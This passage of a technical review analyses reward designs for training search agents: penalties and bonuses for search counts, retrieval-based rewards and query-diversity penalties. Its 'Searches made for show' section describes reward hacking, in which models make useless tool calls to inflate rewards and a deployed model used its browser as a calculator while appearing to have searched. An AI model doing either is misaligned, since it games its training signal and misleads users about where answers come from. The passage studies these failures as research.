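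The two papers' step-level rates (2.3% and 19.5%) also differ, but a difference in definition explains less of the gap than the SAAS paper's main text suggests. This is because the formula in its appendix follows HiPRAG in checking whether the model's own answer to the query agrees with the retrieved documents, not whether the evidence was already sufficient.

The HiPRAG models probably behaved differently too. On TriviaQA, a 7B HiPRAG model made 2.04 searches per question in Tang and colleagues' evaluation and 0.97 in Sun and colleagues'. A different checkpoint or prompt could explain this, since HiPRAG depends on a special step format that the standard search prompt does not specify. Scoring also matters, because HiPRAG is trained with a looser measure than exact match, one that accepts longer answers. Sun and colleagues reported an exact-match score of only 35.9% for HiPRAG-7B, but many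 of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

### Does a correct answer from memory show knowledge?

SEM, SAAS and IKEA treat a correct answer without search as a sign that the model did not need to search. HiPRAG makes a similar assumption about each query. The assumption can fail in several ways.

SEM treats a question as known after a single correct answer, so random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions makes a quarter of the unknown ones look known. Similarly, one lucky trial answer in AutoSearch makes every later search count as redundant. SAAS requires two correct answers out of four, which is better, but a guess between two options still usually passes. Its training data includes two-option comparison questions from HotpotQA, which may have contributed to its drop in accuracy on HotpotQA.

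The small penalty in SAAS limits the damage from a wrong label. If a model answers a question correctly half the time from memory and 90% of the time after one search, SAAS will usually label the question as not needing a search. Searching would still earn an average reward of about 0.86, against 0.50 for answering from memory. The small penalty doesn't limit the damage in groups where every search-enabled answer is correct, because normalisation then removes the effect of the penalty's size. More attempts without search would make the labels more reliable but would take more compute.

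A model can memorise the answer to a training question without becoming better at similar ones. It would then pass the test on that question and might learn to skip searches on others that resemble it. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions answerable without search nearly doubled between steps 100 and 300, which they treat as growing capability. Their training settings specify a single pass through the data, so the model had probably not practised each question before the test. Memorisation during this training is therefore an unlikely cause, but the questions could have appeared in the model's original training data. Updating the labels does not solve this problem, because it would record a memorised answer as knowledge.

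Some developers encourage memorisation. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, R1-Searcher++ rewrites retrieved facts as if they came from the model's memory, then trains the model on them so that it searches less later. This works as long as the facts stay true.

The experiments with SEM, HiPRAG, AutoSearch and SAAS all use Wikipedia text from 2018. If a model recalls an answer that was correct when the dataset was made, the test counts it as knowledge even if the fact has since changed. A newer, correct memory can also fail to match an old reference answer. Training therefore teaches the model how well its memory matches a fixed snapshot, which may be a poor guide to when a user's question needs a search.

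HiPRAG partly guards against outdated memory, because it compares the model's memory with the search results instead of with a reference answer. If the search engine were up to date, an outdated memory would differ from the results, and the search would count as needed. The experiments could not test this because they used a 2018 index.

Even an up-to-date index does not fully solve the problem. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the agent searches for the current chief executive of the chipmaker AMD and finds Lisa Su. If the model already knew her name, this search would be flagged as unnecessary, although only a search could confirm that she still held the job. None of the five methods separates facts that can change from facts that cannot. A developer using SAAS could put questions about office-holders, prices and records in the undetermined category, where searches are not penalised.

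## Rewarding extra searches on hard questions

Efficiency penalties are meant for models that search too much. On hard questions, models often search too little. The first queries find nothing useful, and a model used to easier questions answers anyway. *Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a riddle about a racing driver who set a Formula One age record, drove for three teams and later raced car number 26 in endurance events. One 7B model guessed Nico Hülkenberg before its first search. It ran two rounds of queries, several of them about him, and then gave his name even though it had noted that he didn't fit. A second 7B model ran 12 queries over three rounds. The first eight didn't find the answer, but "No.26 car F1 drivers" then returned a page about Daniil Kvyat, the right driver.

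Shi and colleagues argue that the usual training data gives a model little practice at recovering from a failed search, because the model can answer many Wikipedia questions from memory and the pages contain little noise. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) add in *LEXIHORIZON* that a sensible query can miss the evidence because the page uses a different name for the same thing. Both groups therefore reward the model for searching.

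### DeepDiver's bonus when only searching works

DeepDiver, the agent that found Kvyat, trains with GRPO on groups of 14 trajectories. Its bonus applies to a group when

- every trajectory that ran no search was wrong, and
- at least one trajectory that searched was right.

Each correct trajectory that searched then earns 1.0 on top of the rewards for accuracy and format. If any trajectory succeeds without searching, none gets the bonus.

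This resembles the "search needed" label in SAAS, but DeepDiver doesn't force any attempts to run without search. If all 14 trajectories search, the first condition holds automatically, even for a question the model could have answered from memory.

The rule probably gives the model very little extra incentive to search. Whenever it applies, every correct trajectory has searched and so gets the bonus. In the fragrance group, A and B go from 1 to 2 while C and D stay at 0. The mean and the standard deviation both double, so under standard GRPO, which Shi and colleagues use, the advantages are still +1 and −1. The bonus can increase the weight of correctness relative to format, but not the weight of searching relative to correctness. It is also the same for one search as for seven rounds, the maximum, so it gives the model no direct reason to try again after a failure.

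The trained agent searched more than the model it started from. Shi and colleagues first trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and then applied reinforcement learning with the bonus. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of search rounds in brackets; each round can contain up to five queries. All four test sets are in Chinese, and WebPuzzle is the group's own set of 275 hard questions.

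| Test set | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebPuzzle | 17.0% (2.24) | 27.9% (1.85) | 37.6% (2.51) |
| C-SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 65.3% (1.96) | 75.5% (1.35) | 81.9% (1.90) |
| FRAMES (multi-hop) | 30.9% (2.74) | 35.1% (1.73) | 44.5% (2.57) |
| Bamboogle | 40.8% (2.13) | 48.4% (1.24) | 63.4% (2.07) |

Compared with the imitation stage, reinforcement learning added 0.5 to 0.9 search rounds and 6 to 15 points of accuracy. But on three of the four sets, the final agent searched slightly less than the untrained model, which was far less accurate, so the number of rounds explains little of the accuracy. It seems that imitation cut the searching and reinforcement learning restored it. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 1.2 to 1.5 rounds on these sets because it already has a great deal of knowledge, and the small model learned to stop early from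 it without having that knowledge.

Shi and colleagues report no run without the bonus, and most of the gain on WebPuzzle came after they switched from a lenient grader to a strict one. Accuracy was 29.1% after 80 training steps, when they made the switch, and rose to 37.6% by step 120. Continuing with the lenient grader brought almost no improvement.

Shi and colleagues also describe DeepDiver as adapting its effort to a question's difficulty. It averaged 2.34 rounds on the easier WebPuzzle questions and 2.60 on the harder ones, an 11% increase. DeepSeek-R1, with no such training, went from 1.30 to 1.58, a 22% increase. DeepDiver mostly searches more on all questions, easy or hard, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it over-searches on simple tasks.

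In an English-language test, the value of extra searching depended heavily on the question. The test compared DeepDiver with R1-Searcher, an earlier agent trained on Wikipedia questions. On a translated WebPuzzle, DeepDiver made 14.7 queries per question and scored 26.1%, while R1-Searcher made 1.9 and scored 13.7%. That is about 100 extra queries for each extra correct answer. On HotpotQA, DeepDiver made 10.4 queries per question and scored 58.4%, while R1-Searcher made 2.3 and scored 57.9%. That is about 1,600 extra queries for each extra correct answer, and a half-point difference on 300 questions is well within the noise. These scores are averages across three model judges that disagreed badly. With R1-Searcher's own judge, DeepDiver trailed by almost 11 points on HotpotQA and led by only 2.5 on WebPuzzle.

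### ReZero's reward for every retry

Dao and Le (2025), in *ReZero*, pay for each search after the first. With *m* as the number of searches and *b* as a positive constant, the extra reward is

- *b*(*m* − 1) if the model searched and its output ends with a complete answer,
- 0 otherwise.

They suggest the amount could shrink with each retry. The rule requires a complete answer, but not a correct one, and it doesn't check that the earlier search failed. So Trajectory A's second search on the fragrance question would count as a retry, even though it was just the second hop.

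This is the only experiment here in which the two runs differed only in whether they included the retry reward, but it is very small. Dao and Le trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 309 passages about a space mission and tested it on 32 others. Accuracy peaked at 46.88% (15 correct answers) after 250 steps with the retry reward, and at 25.00% (8 correct answers) after 350 steps without it. The difference of 22 points has a standard error of about 12, and picking each run's best result on the same 32 test items makes it even less reliable.

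Both runs then collapsed to 0%, the one with the retry reward by step 450 and the one without it by step 700. Dao and Le suggest overfitting, instability in GRPO or a poor balance between the rewards as possible causes. They report no search counts, so it is unclear whether the higher peak came from better second queries, more searches of the same quality or luck. Without the counts, we also can't tell whether the model was making more and more retries before it collapsed.

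### LexiHorizon's bonus up to 30 calls

Nong and colleagues designed their bonus with reward hacking in mind. A model judge grades the answer *y* as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the reward for accuracy is 0.9*y*. The bonus is

min(0.005*N*, 0.15) × 0.9*y*,

where *N* is the number of tool calls. Each call adds 0.5% to the accuracy reward until the bonus reaches its maximum of 15% at 30 calls. A wrong answer earns no bonus, and a partly correct answer earns a proportionate one. There are separate penalties for bad formatting and repeated content.

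The cap keeps the bonus from outweighing the grade. A "mostly correct" answer with 30 calls earns 0.675 × 1.15 = 0.78, which is below the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no calls. But the cap doesn't guarantee that extra calls help. A model that is right 80% of the time without searching would lose no reward on average if 30 calls cut its accuracy to 70%, since 0.70 × 1.15 is just over 0.80.

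The resulting 9B agent beat the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on three sets of hard web questions, by 8.7 points on XBench (59.8% against 51.1%), 3.9 on WebWalkerQA and 2.1 on BrowseComp-ZH. Part of the gain may come from the agent finishing more often, because the share of trajectories with a valid answer rose from 87.6% to 99.9%.

Two other changes in the training set-up had large effects while the bonus stayed the same:

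| Training set-up, all with the bonus | XBench accuracy | Valid answers | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context, only the latest five results kept in full | 59.8% | 99.9% | 54.9 |
| Long context, all results kept | 49.6% | 96.0% | 29.5 |
| Half the context, only the latest five results kept in full | 22.8% | 67.0% | Not given; fell during training |

With all results kept, the model did worse than the untrained one on all three test sets, despite the bonus. With half the context, many trajectories hit the limit before answering. They earned no credit for an answer and therefore no bonus, so the model learned to search less. Jayadas and colleagues suspected the same kind of hidden penalty in their own runs.

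The bonus also doesn't easily explain the 54.9 calls in the best set-up, because it stops growing at 30 calls. After that, another call adds to the reward only if it improves the answer. Nong and colleagues suggest that clearing old results out of the context helped the model to keep searching.

Of the three designs, then, only ReZero has a comparison that isolates the bonus:

| Design | What the comparison changes | Accuracy | Searching |
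|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDiver, WebPuzzle | All of reinforcement learning, including the bonus | 27.9% → 37.6% | 1.85 → 2.51 rounds |
| ReZero, 32 test items | The retry reward only | 25.0% → 46.9% (peaks) | Not reported |
| LexiHorizon, XBench | All of reinforcement learning, including the bonus | 51.1% → 59.8% | Not reported before training; 54.9 calls after, over all evaluations |

### Searches made for show

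A reward that counts calls doesn't measure whether the calls were useful. The three rules score the fragrance trajectories as follows, counting only the answer and the bonus, with *b* = 0.1 for ReZero:

| Trajectory | Searches | Answer | DeepDiver | ReZero | LexiHorizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Right | 2 | 1.1 | 0.909 |
| B | 3 | Right | 2 | 1.2 | 0.914 |
| C | 0 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
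| D | 1 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReZero and LexiHorizon both rank B above A because of B's redundant third search. Gating prevents a wrong answer from earning LexiHorizon's bonus, but the model can still increase its reward by making useless calls when it already has the answer. Suppose four trajectories all answer correctly from memory and then make 0, 10, 20 and 30 pointless calls. Their LexiHorizon rewards rise from 0.9 to 1.035, and after normalisation their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The update therefore strongly reinforces the trajectory with 30 pointless calls. LexiHorizon also counts every kind of tool call, including page readers and Python, so a line of Python that adds two numbers adds as much to the reward as a good query.

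OpenAI found a similar behaviour in a deployed model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This appeared with GPT-5.1, and the paper classes it as a new form of reward hacking. A reward for using the web tool would teach this behaviour if it checked only whether a call took place, since typing a sum into the browser counts as a call and requires no thought about what to look up.

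This behaviour misleads the user, because the answer seems to be based on a search but comes from the model's memory. OpenAI tests for it in the 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and groups it with other kinds of deception.

Calculator hacking is rare but persistent. Williams and colleagues measured it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses in a filtered sample of ChatGPT traffic, or about one in 2,800. By having the model continue real past conversations, they had predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. This was their largest error, and they attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated and real set-ups. A developer who tests for searches made for show should therefore use the same tools as the live product. Simulation can still help discover such behaviour, since they found that an automated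 audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have caught calculator hacking before release.

A model can also run a real search and then fail to use what it found. Nong and colleagues saw this when they checked whether it was safe to delete old results. In 44 of the 55 trajectories where a deleted result had contained evidence for the answer, the model had already recorded that evidence in its reasoning. The 11 failures were all among the 32 of these trajectories that had more than 40 calls. Nothing suggests that these searches were for show, but a bonus for calls would have rewarded them too.

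### Choosing between a bonus and a penalty

Whether to reward or penalize extra searches depends on the question and the model. A bonus makes sense when correct answers usually take several attempts at the query and the model tends to stop after one or two, while a penalty suits cases where the model can already answer without the extra search.

The first thing to check is the model's starting behaviour. Tang and colleagues' answer-only models ended up searching on every question they could have answered from memory, and a bonus would have made that worse. DeepDiver started from a model that had copied the short searches of a more knowledgeable one, so there was a better reason to encourage searching. A model that never searches produces no successful searches for a gated bonus to reward, which is one reason to begin with imitation, as Shi and colleagues did.

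The search budget should determine the cap on the bonus. A cap of 30 calls may be reasonable for questions that take dozens of searches, but on two-hop questions it would reward 28 unneeded calls. A developer can set the cap near the number of searches that correct trajectories typically use on the training questions, and can still penalise very long trajectories, as Harness-1 does from 20 turns. The context limit has to leave room for the extra searches, or the bonus will have as little effect as it did in LexiHorizon's half-context run.

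Question difficulty is the hardest part to get right, because a gated bonus, like a gated penalty, has no effect when every trajectory in a group fails. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, about 23% of groups of 14 will contain no successes. Shi and colleagues limited this problem by training mostly on questions that DeepSeek-R1 could answer. It answered all but 1,000 of their 7,000 training questions correctly at least once in four attempts.

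ReZero's reward still has an effect in groups where every trajectory is wrong, which is where persistence matters most, but there it only ranks the trajectories by how many searches they made. IKEA's small fixed reward for a wrong answer after searching is a safer compromise because it doesn't grow with the number of searches.

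## Rewarding what a query retrieves

A reward can score each query by what the search engine returned, whereas rewards and penalties that count searches do not distinguish good queries from bad ones. The idea of scoring queries by their results predates language-model agents. In 2017, Nogueira and Cho trained a network to rewrite queries so that they returned more relevant documents, and in 2018, Buck and colleagues at Google trained one to rephrase questions so that they got better answers.

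### What answer-only training leaves unlearned

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, a different group from the developers of OTC, trained 3B and 7B models with GRPO on exact match alone. They then looked for three faults in the agents' trajectories on the seven usual test sets:

- **No search:** the agent answered from memory.
- **Duplicate queries:** it sent the same query more than once.
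- **Invalid searches:** it left out a marker, for example, or sent a blank query.

At 3B, 23.4% of trajectories had at least one fault. The paper's other figures imply about 11% at 7B. Faulty trajectories did much worse:

| | 3B, faulty | 3B, no fault | 7B, faulty | 7B, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results contained the answer | 43.2% | 64.5% | 37.4% | 67.9% |
| Exact match | 19.8% | 52.0% | 17.4% | 56.9% |

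The table probably overstates the harm. Hard questions may cause both repeated queries and wrong answers, and a trajectory without a search has no results that could contain the answer. Wang and colleagues also don't describe testing whether the agent needed to search, so some of their "no search" faults may be cases where it was right not to. The 3B exact-match figures together imply an overall score of about 44.5%, but the paper gives 36.0% for the same agent.

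The faults also explain only a minority of the failures. Among trajectories whose results never contained the answer, a third had a fault with the 3B model and a fifth with the 7B model. In the rest, the agent sent valid queries without repeating any. Removing duplicates and formatting errors would therefore leave most of the failures, because the queries are not good enough.

An answer-only reward helps little with this because it can also discourage good queries, as it did in trajectory D. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent was asked to name a French nobleman's paternal grandfather. The agent sensibly searched for the nobleman's father, but then gave the father's name as the answer.

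### Scoring a query by its results

The most direct signal is retrieval recall, the share of the needed documents that the search returned. DeepRetrieval, a 2025 method that trains a model to write single queries, uses recall as its reward. When an agent sends several queries, the reward also has to be divided among them. One option is to reward only new evidence, the measure described earlier that ignores documents the agent has already found. StepSearch rewards new information in this way and also penalizes results the agent has already received.

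Another 2025 method, Information Gain-based Policy Optimization, needs a reference answer but no labelled documents. It measures how much each search changes the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, *a*\*:

gain from search *t* = *p*(*a*\* | trajectory up to search *t*) − *p*(*a*\* | trajectory up to search *t* − 1).

Suppose an agent working on the fragrance question finds the perfume page, then finds it again with a reworded query, and only then looks up Britney Spears. The two labelled documents are the perfume page and the page about her. The probabilities here are invented, starting from 0.02 before any search:

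| Query | Recall of this query alone | New evidence | Probability of the answer afterwards | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Curious fragrance information" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.30 | +0.28 |
| "Curious perfume singer" | 1/2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "Britney Spears birthplace" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.95 | +0.65 |

The repeat gets full credit for recall but none under the other two signals. The changes in probability add up to the final probability minus the starting one, so, as with new evidence, an agent can't increase the total by finding the same page repeatedly.

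The two signals reward the first query differently. The jump to 0.30 assumes that the model can partly recall where Britney Spears was born. If it couldn't recall this at all, retrieving her name might leave the probability near 0.02, and the first query would get almost no reward even though the third depended on it. The new-evidence signal rewards the first query in both cases. If the model already gave the correct answer a probability near 1, the probability signal would give almost no reward for any search, while the new-evidence signal would still reward two unnecessary searches.

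Either signal helps most when the training algorithm can apply it to the query that produced it. Standard GRPO doesn't do this, so it would still reinforce a redundant query in a good trajectory.

### Training on retrieval first

The method that Wang and colleagues propose is called DeSA, for Decoupling Search-and-Answering. It has two stages. In the first, the reward is 1 if any returned passage contains the reference answer and 0 if none does. In the second, the reward is exact match alone. At 3B the results were:

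| | Faulty trajectories | Results contained the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after stage 1 | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after stage 2 | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

These figures appear to pool all the questions. DeSA averaged 0.363 at 3B and 0.418 at 7B across the seven test sets, compared with 0.336 and 0.396 for Search-R1.

The second stage rewarded only the answer, yet it halved the remaining faults and slightly improved retrieval. So an answer-only reward can improve search behaviour, at least when the model already searches reasonably well.

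The first stage has to end early. In the 3B run, exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, while the retrieval score kept rising. The first-stage reward doesn't depend on the answer, so it gave the model no incentive to keep answering well. When Wang and colleagues started the second stage from later checkpoints, the model took much longer to recover and training was less stable. Developers using this method should track answer accuracy during the first stage and switch to the second when it peaks.

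The need for two separate stages is less clear. A single stage that gave equal weight to retrieval and exact match averaged 0.350, against DeSA's 0.363. Almost 80% of that gap comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, and the two methods differ by at most 1.4 points on the other five datasets. Another random seed could easily reverse the ranking of two runs this close.

Two more complicated rewards for the first stage did slightly worse. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward of any trajectory with a fault cut the fault rate after that stage to 5.1%, but the final average was 0.347. The other reward was the proportion of returned documents that contained the answer. It matched or beat the simple check on TriviaQA and PopQA but did worse on all four multi-hop sets, for an average of 0.354. A likely reason is that a page needed for the first hop usually doesn't contain the final answer, so retrieving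 it lowers the proportion.

### A charge for surplus retrievals

Recall never falls when an agent searches again. A model trained on recall can therefore flood its context with passages in the hope that one of them is useful. DeSA's set-up limits this, since an agent gets at most four turns with three passages each. Hao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *DynaSearcher*, an agent from Alibaba Cloud that searches both documents and a database of facts, subtract a charge instead. With *t* as the number of searches and *h* as the number of hops labelled in the dataset, the extra reward is

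0.5 × [recall − max(−0.2, 1 − 0.9^(*t* − *h*))].

They add this to the answer reward, which is at most 1 and at least 0.1 if the format is right.

The penalty is mild, since the first surplus search on a two-hop question lowers the reward by 0.05, while finding a missing document adds 0.25. That search therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than a 20% chance of finding the document, even before counting its effect on the answer. The four original fragrance trajectories are ranked sensibly, with rewards of 1.50 for A, 1.45 for B, 0.41 for D and 0.20 for C. A loses nothing for its two searches, B loses 0.05 for its third, and D gets credit for finding the singer.

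But the formula also gives a small bonus for using fewer searches than the labelled number, whether or not the answer is right. On a two-hop question, a model that never searches gets 0.1, and one that searches twice and finds nothing gets 0. A model that still writes poor queries could therefore learn to avoid searching. Setting the lower limit to 0 instead of −0.2 would remove the bonus.

Hao and colleagues tested their reward terms only together, so the penalty's individual effect is unknown, and they report no search counts. But their ablation of a 7B agent suggests where the gain came from. In the table below, cover exact match counts a response as correct if it contains the reference answer.

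| | Without the extra rewards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, sets used in training | 38.0% | 46.8% |
| Cover exact match, sets used in training | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| Exact match, other sets | 24.7% | 30.0% |
| Cover exact match, other sets | 33.6% | 34.0% |

Most of the gain probably came from the agent stating its answers more concisely, since exact match rose by five to nine points and cover exact match by about two at most. Both measures should have risen by similar amounts if the agent had mainly learned to find more answers.

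### The test that found no benefit

Some of the Search-R1 team had already tested a retrieval reward and found it unhelpful. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, used this reward, where *f* is 0.2 for 3B models and 0.4 for 7B models:

| Answer | Format | Results contained the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
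| Right | Right | Either | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Either | 1 − *f* |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | *f* + 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | No | *f* |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either | 0 |

The comparison runs used the same reward without the extra 0.1. Both sets of runs started from base models, and the scores are average exact match over the seven test sets:

| Model | Without the retrieval bonus | With it |
|---|---|---|
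| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The bonus lowered the score in three of the four comparisons and barely changed it in the fourth. Larger bonuses made the 7B PPO model perform even worse. Jin and colleagues conclude that the answer reward is enough for a model to learn to write good queries, because a search that finds the right passage already makes a correct answer more likely.

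That conclusion is too broad, because the study is good evidence against this bonus but only weak evidence against rewards that score each query. The bonus applies to the whole trajectory, and only when the answer is wrong, so it can't distinguish good queries from bad ones among the correct trajectories. It also gives no credit for the first hop. Trajectory D found the singer but never retrieved a passage that named McComb, so it receives 0.4 at 7B, the same as C, which didn't search at all.

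DeSA doesn't overturn that finding. Its single-stage version comes closest to retesting it, since it also checks whether the results contain the answer, though it rewards this whether the final answer is right or wrong. This version averages 0.350, only 1.4 points above the Search-R1 score. That Search-R1 score probably comes from Jin and colleagues' run, since it is identical to the one they report.

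In the same empirical study, adding only a format reward, with no retrieval bonus, raised the 3B base model from 0.312 to 0.382 with GRPO and from 0.303 to 0.389 with PPO, both above DeSA's 0.363. The two methods are not direct substitutes, because DeSA started from instruction-tuned models, and with GRPO the format reward didn't help those at 3B or 7B. But a developer who can choose the starting model may gain more from a base model and a format reward than from a separate retrieval stage.

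This baseline also weakens the case for a method that needs neither labelled documents nor a judge. Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, in *SubSearch* (2026), reward a query for its similarity to its own results:

answerability = average cosine similarity between the query and its top three results.

A second term rewards splitting a question into parts that cover it without overlapping. Like the bonus in the empirical study, both terms count only when the final answer is wrong. Starting from the 3B base model, SubSearch averaged 0.367, well above the 0.312 of answer-only training. However, SubSearch includes a format reward, and a format reward alone reached 0.382. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, SubSearch averaged 0.303, below the 0.336 of answer-only training.

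Answerability is a doubtful signal because it measures whether the results match the query's topic, not whether the agent needed them. A repeated query gets the same score it got the first time, and a query about the wrong singer scores well if it returns pages about that singer.

Petcu and colleagues quote an average score of 0.294 for StepSearch's 3B base model on the four multi-hop sets, compared with 0.308 for the PPO model with a format reward. StepSearch did better on MuSiQue (0.181 against 0.150), but it was trained on MuSiQue.

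### Judging each search separately

The best evidence that a retrieval reward can help comes from Ma and colleagues. They had DeepSeek-R1 read whole trajectories, including the search results, and give each search two marks of 0 or 1. One is for necessity, meaning that the search made progress towards the answer, and the other is for the quality of the query. The score is

score = necessity × quality,

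so a well-written but redundant query gets 0. In the three-search example above, a reliable judge would give 1, 0 and 1. They then trained a 3B model on 10,000 of these labelled trajectories to predict the score, and used its predictions as a small reward at the end of each search. They call this a tool-call reward model.

| Model | Answer-only reward | With the tool-call reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 32.8% | 34.9% |
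| 3B, GRPO | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| 7B, PPO | 37.9% | 40.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 46.9% | 48.6% |

The gains are small, between 1.2 and 2.2 points, but they appear in all four comparisons. The GRPO baselines are also strong. The 3B answer-only model scored 42.3%, while other groups report 33.6% for a Search-R1 model of the same size. In a profiled 3B run, the extra model made each training step 8.8% longer.

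Two ablations support scoring each search separately. A reward model that gave one score to the whole trajectory did worse than answer-only training. Using only the quality mark led to too many searches and the lowest accuracy. Using only the necessity mark reduced searches but was less accurate than using both marks.

A reward for good queries can make a model search less even without an efficiency penalty, depending on how GRPO compares these scores. Errors early in a trajectory tend to spoil the searches that follow, so later searches score lower on average. If GRPO compares all the searches in a group with one another, the later ones tend to get negative advantages, and the model learns to stop sooner. Ma and colleagues avoided this by comparing first searches only with first searches, second with second, and so on. With this method, the model averaged 2.72 searches and 42.5% accuracy,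 compared with 2.36 searches and 41.2% accuracy when all searches were compared together.

They also apply the reward's weight, 0.01 for GRPO, after dividing by the standard deviation, so the division can't cancel it.

Human annotators checked 100 of the labelled trajectories and judged 89% of the necessity marks correct, and the same share of the quality marks. A panel of three models judged 86% and 75% correct, respectively. The small weight limits the damage from random errors, but not from consistent ones. For example, if the judge always prefers long, specific queries, training will favour them whatever they return.

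*Careful Queries, Credible Results* applies a judge to a narrower skill. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B agent that searches the live web through Google, where operators can limit results to one site or to recent pages. With such a date filter, a query about California's minimum wage can avoid an outdated article. The reward for a well-formatted trajectory is

0.4 × (judge finds the answer correct) + 0.4 × F1 + 0.2 × (judge finds that operators improved the results).

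If this comes to zero, the agent still gets 0.1 for having tried an operator.

That consolation reward raised the share of queries with operators from under 10% to over 75%. Adding the judge then raised F1 from 50.6% to 55.1% on HotpotQA and from 64.6% to 73.1% on Bamboogle, but lowered it by more than a point on both NQ and TriviaQA. Dai and colleagues introduced the judge's marks for the answer and for the operators at the same time, so they can't show that judging the retrieval caused the gains.

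One of their examples shows why using an operator shouldn't count as a success in itself. Asked about an old carpet-cleaner advertisement, the agent limited its first query to Wikipedia and found nothing useful. It found the answer when it ran the same query without the restriction.

### Labels, matching and search engines

Multi-hop datasets such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue come with labelled documents, but logs of real users' questions do not. DeSA and the empirical study don't need these labels because they check whether the search results contain the answer. This check misses first-hop pages and answers worded differently, and it also gives credit for accidental matches. For example, if the answer to a comparison question is "no" and the code doesn't compare whole words, a search gets credit for any passage containing "north" or "known".

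An agent can retrieve a correct match and still misunderstand it. Ma and colleagues describe an agent asked to name the writer of the song "Lord Have Mercy on the Working Man". Its first search returned a passage that named Kostas as the writer and Travis Tritt as the singer. The agent then searched for Kostas, got a page about a different musician with that name, and answered "Travis Tritt". This trajectory would get full marks under any recall reward, so the correctness of the answer still has to count for most of the reward or have its own training stage.

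A reward based on results also teaches the model to write queries for one particular search engine. Google's search operators, for instance, are useless with the plain Wikipedia index used in most Search-R1 experiments. This risk seems small when only the final answer is rewarded. Jin and colleagues trained 7B agents with a keyword engine and with two versions of a dense engine, then tested each agent with all three and with Google. On Bamboogle, the agents' average score ranged from 0.277 with the keyword engine to 0.528 with Google. The engine used in training mattered much less, and the agent trained with the keyword engine was not the best at using it.

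Those agents had no reward for retrieval, though, and an agent with one might adapt more closely to the search engine it trained with. DynaSearcher, which had a recall reward, provides a partial test. Its developers trained it on a local copy of Wikipedia, and with live web search it still answered 59.6% of questions correctly on three sets absent from its training, ahead of two other trained agents at 56.3% and 50.6%. They did not run the same agent without the recall reward, which would show whether the reward affects how well an agent adapts to a new engine.

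A very poor search engine can make a model stop searching under any of these rewards. When Jin and colleagues trained an agent with an engine that returned random passages, the agent quickly learned not to search, although nothing in the reward penalised searching. A recall reward would not have prevented this, because every trajectory would have scored zero on recall. Before adding such a reward, a developer should write some good queries by hand and check that the engine returns the relevant documents.

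## Rewarding varied queries and penalising repeated ones

Some developers reward varied queries instead of scoring each query by its results, which requires labelled documents, a reference answer or a judge. Variety can be measured without these, by comparing the agent's queries with one another. Different queries usually return different pages, which gives the agent more chances to find the evidence, while repeating a failed query mostly returns the same pages.

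*Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (2018) offers some early support for this. It trained several query rewriters on separate parts of the training data. Together they wrote more varied queries and performed better than a single rewriter. The paper does not establish whether the gain came from the variety or from the extra capacity of several models.

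*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, using the same search engine and tools. The most accurate agents sent far fewer redundant queries. Search styles ranged from switching often between angles to fixing on one candidate and checking it, but no style was decisive. Accuracy closely tracked the share of relevant documents found, with a correlation of 0.99 across the six agents. Repetition therefore looks like a symptom of failing to find evidence, and a reward can remove it without making the agent any better at finding that evidence.

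### DeepDive's penalty for shared words

Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on hard web questions and penalised it for overlapping queries. They treat each query as a set of keywords and compare two sets by Jaccard similarity (shared words over all distinct words). For a trajectory with *T* queries, they average this over all pairs:

*S* = [1 / (*T*(*T* − 1))] × Σ *J*(*q*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ) over all *i* ≠ *j*.

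The reward is then

*r*′ = *r* − 0.1*S*,

where *r* is 1 if every step is in the right format and a judge model accepts the answer, and 0 otherwise. *S* is 0 when no two queries share a word and 1 when all the queries are identical, so the penalty never exceeds 0.1. It is ungated, so it also applies to wrong answers.

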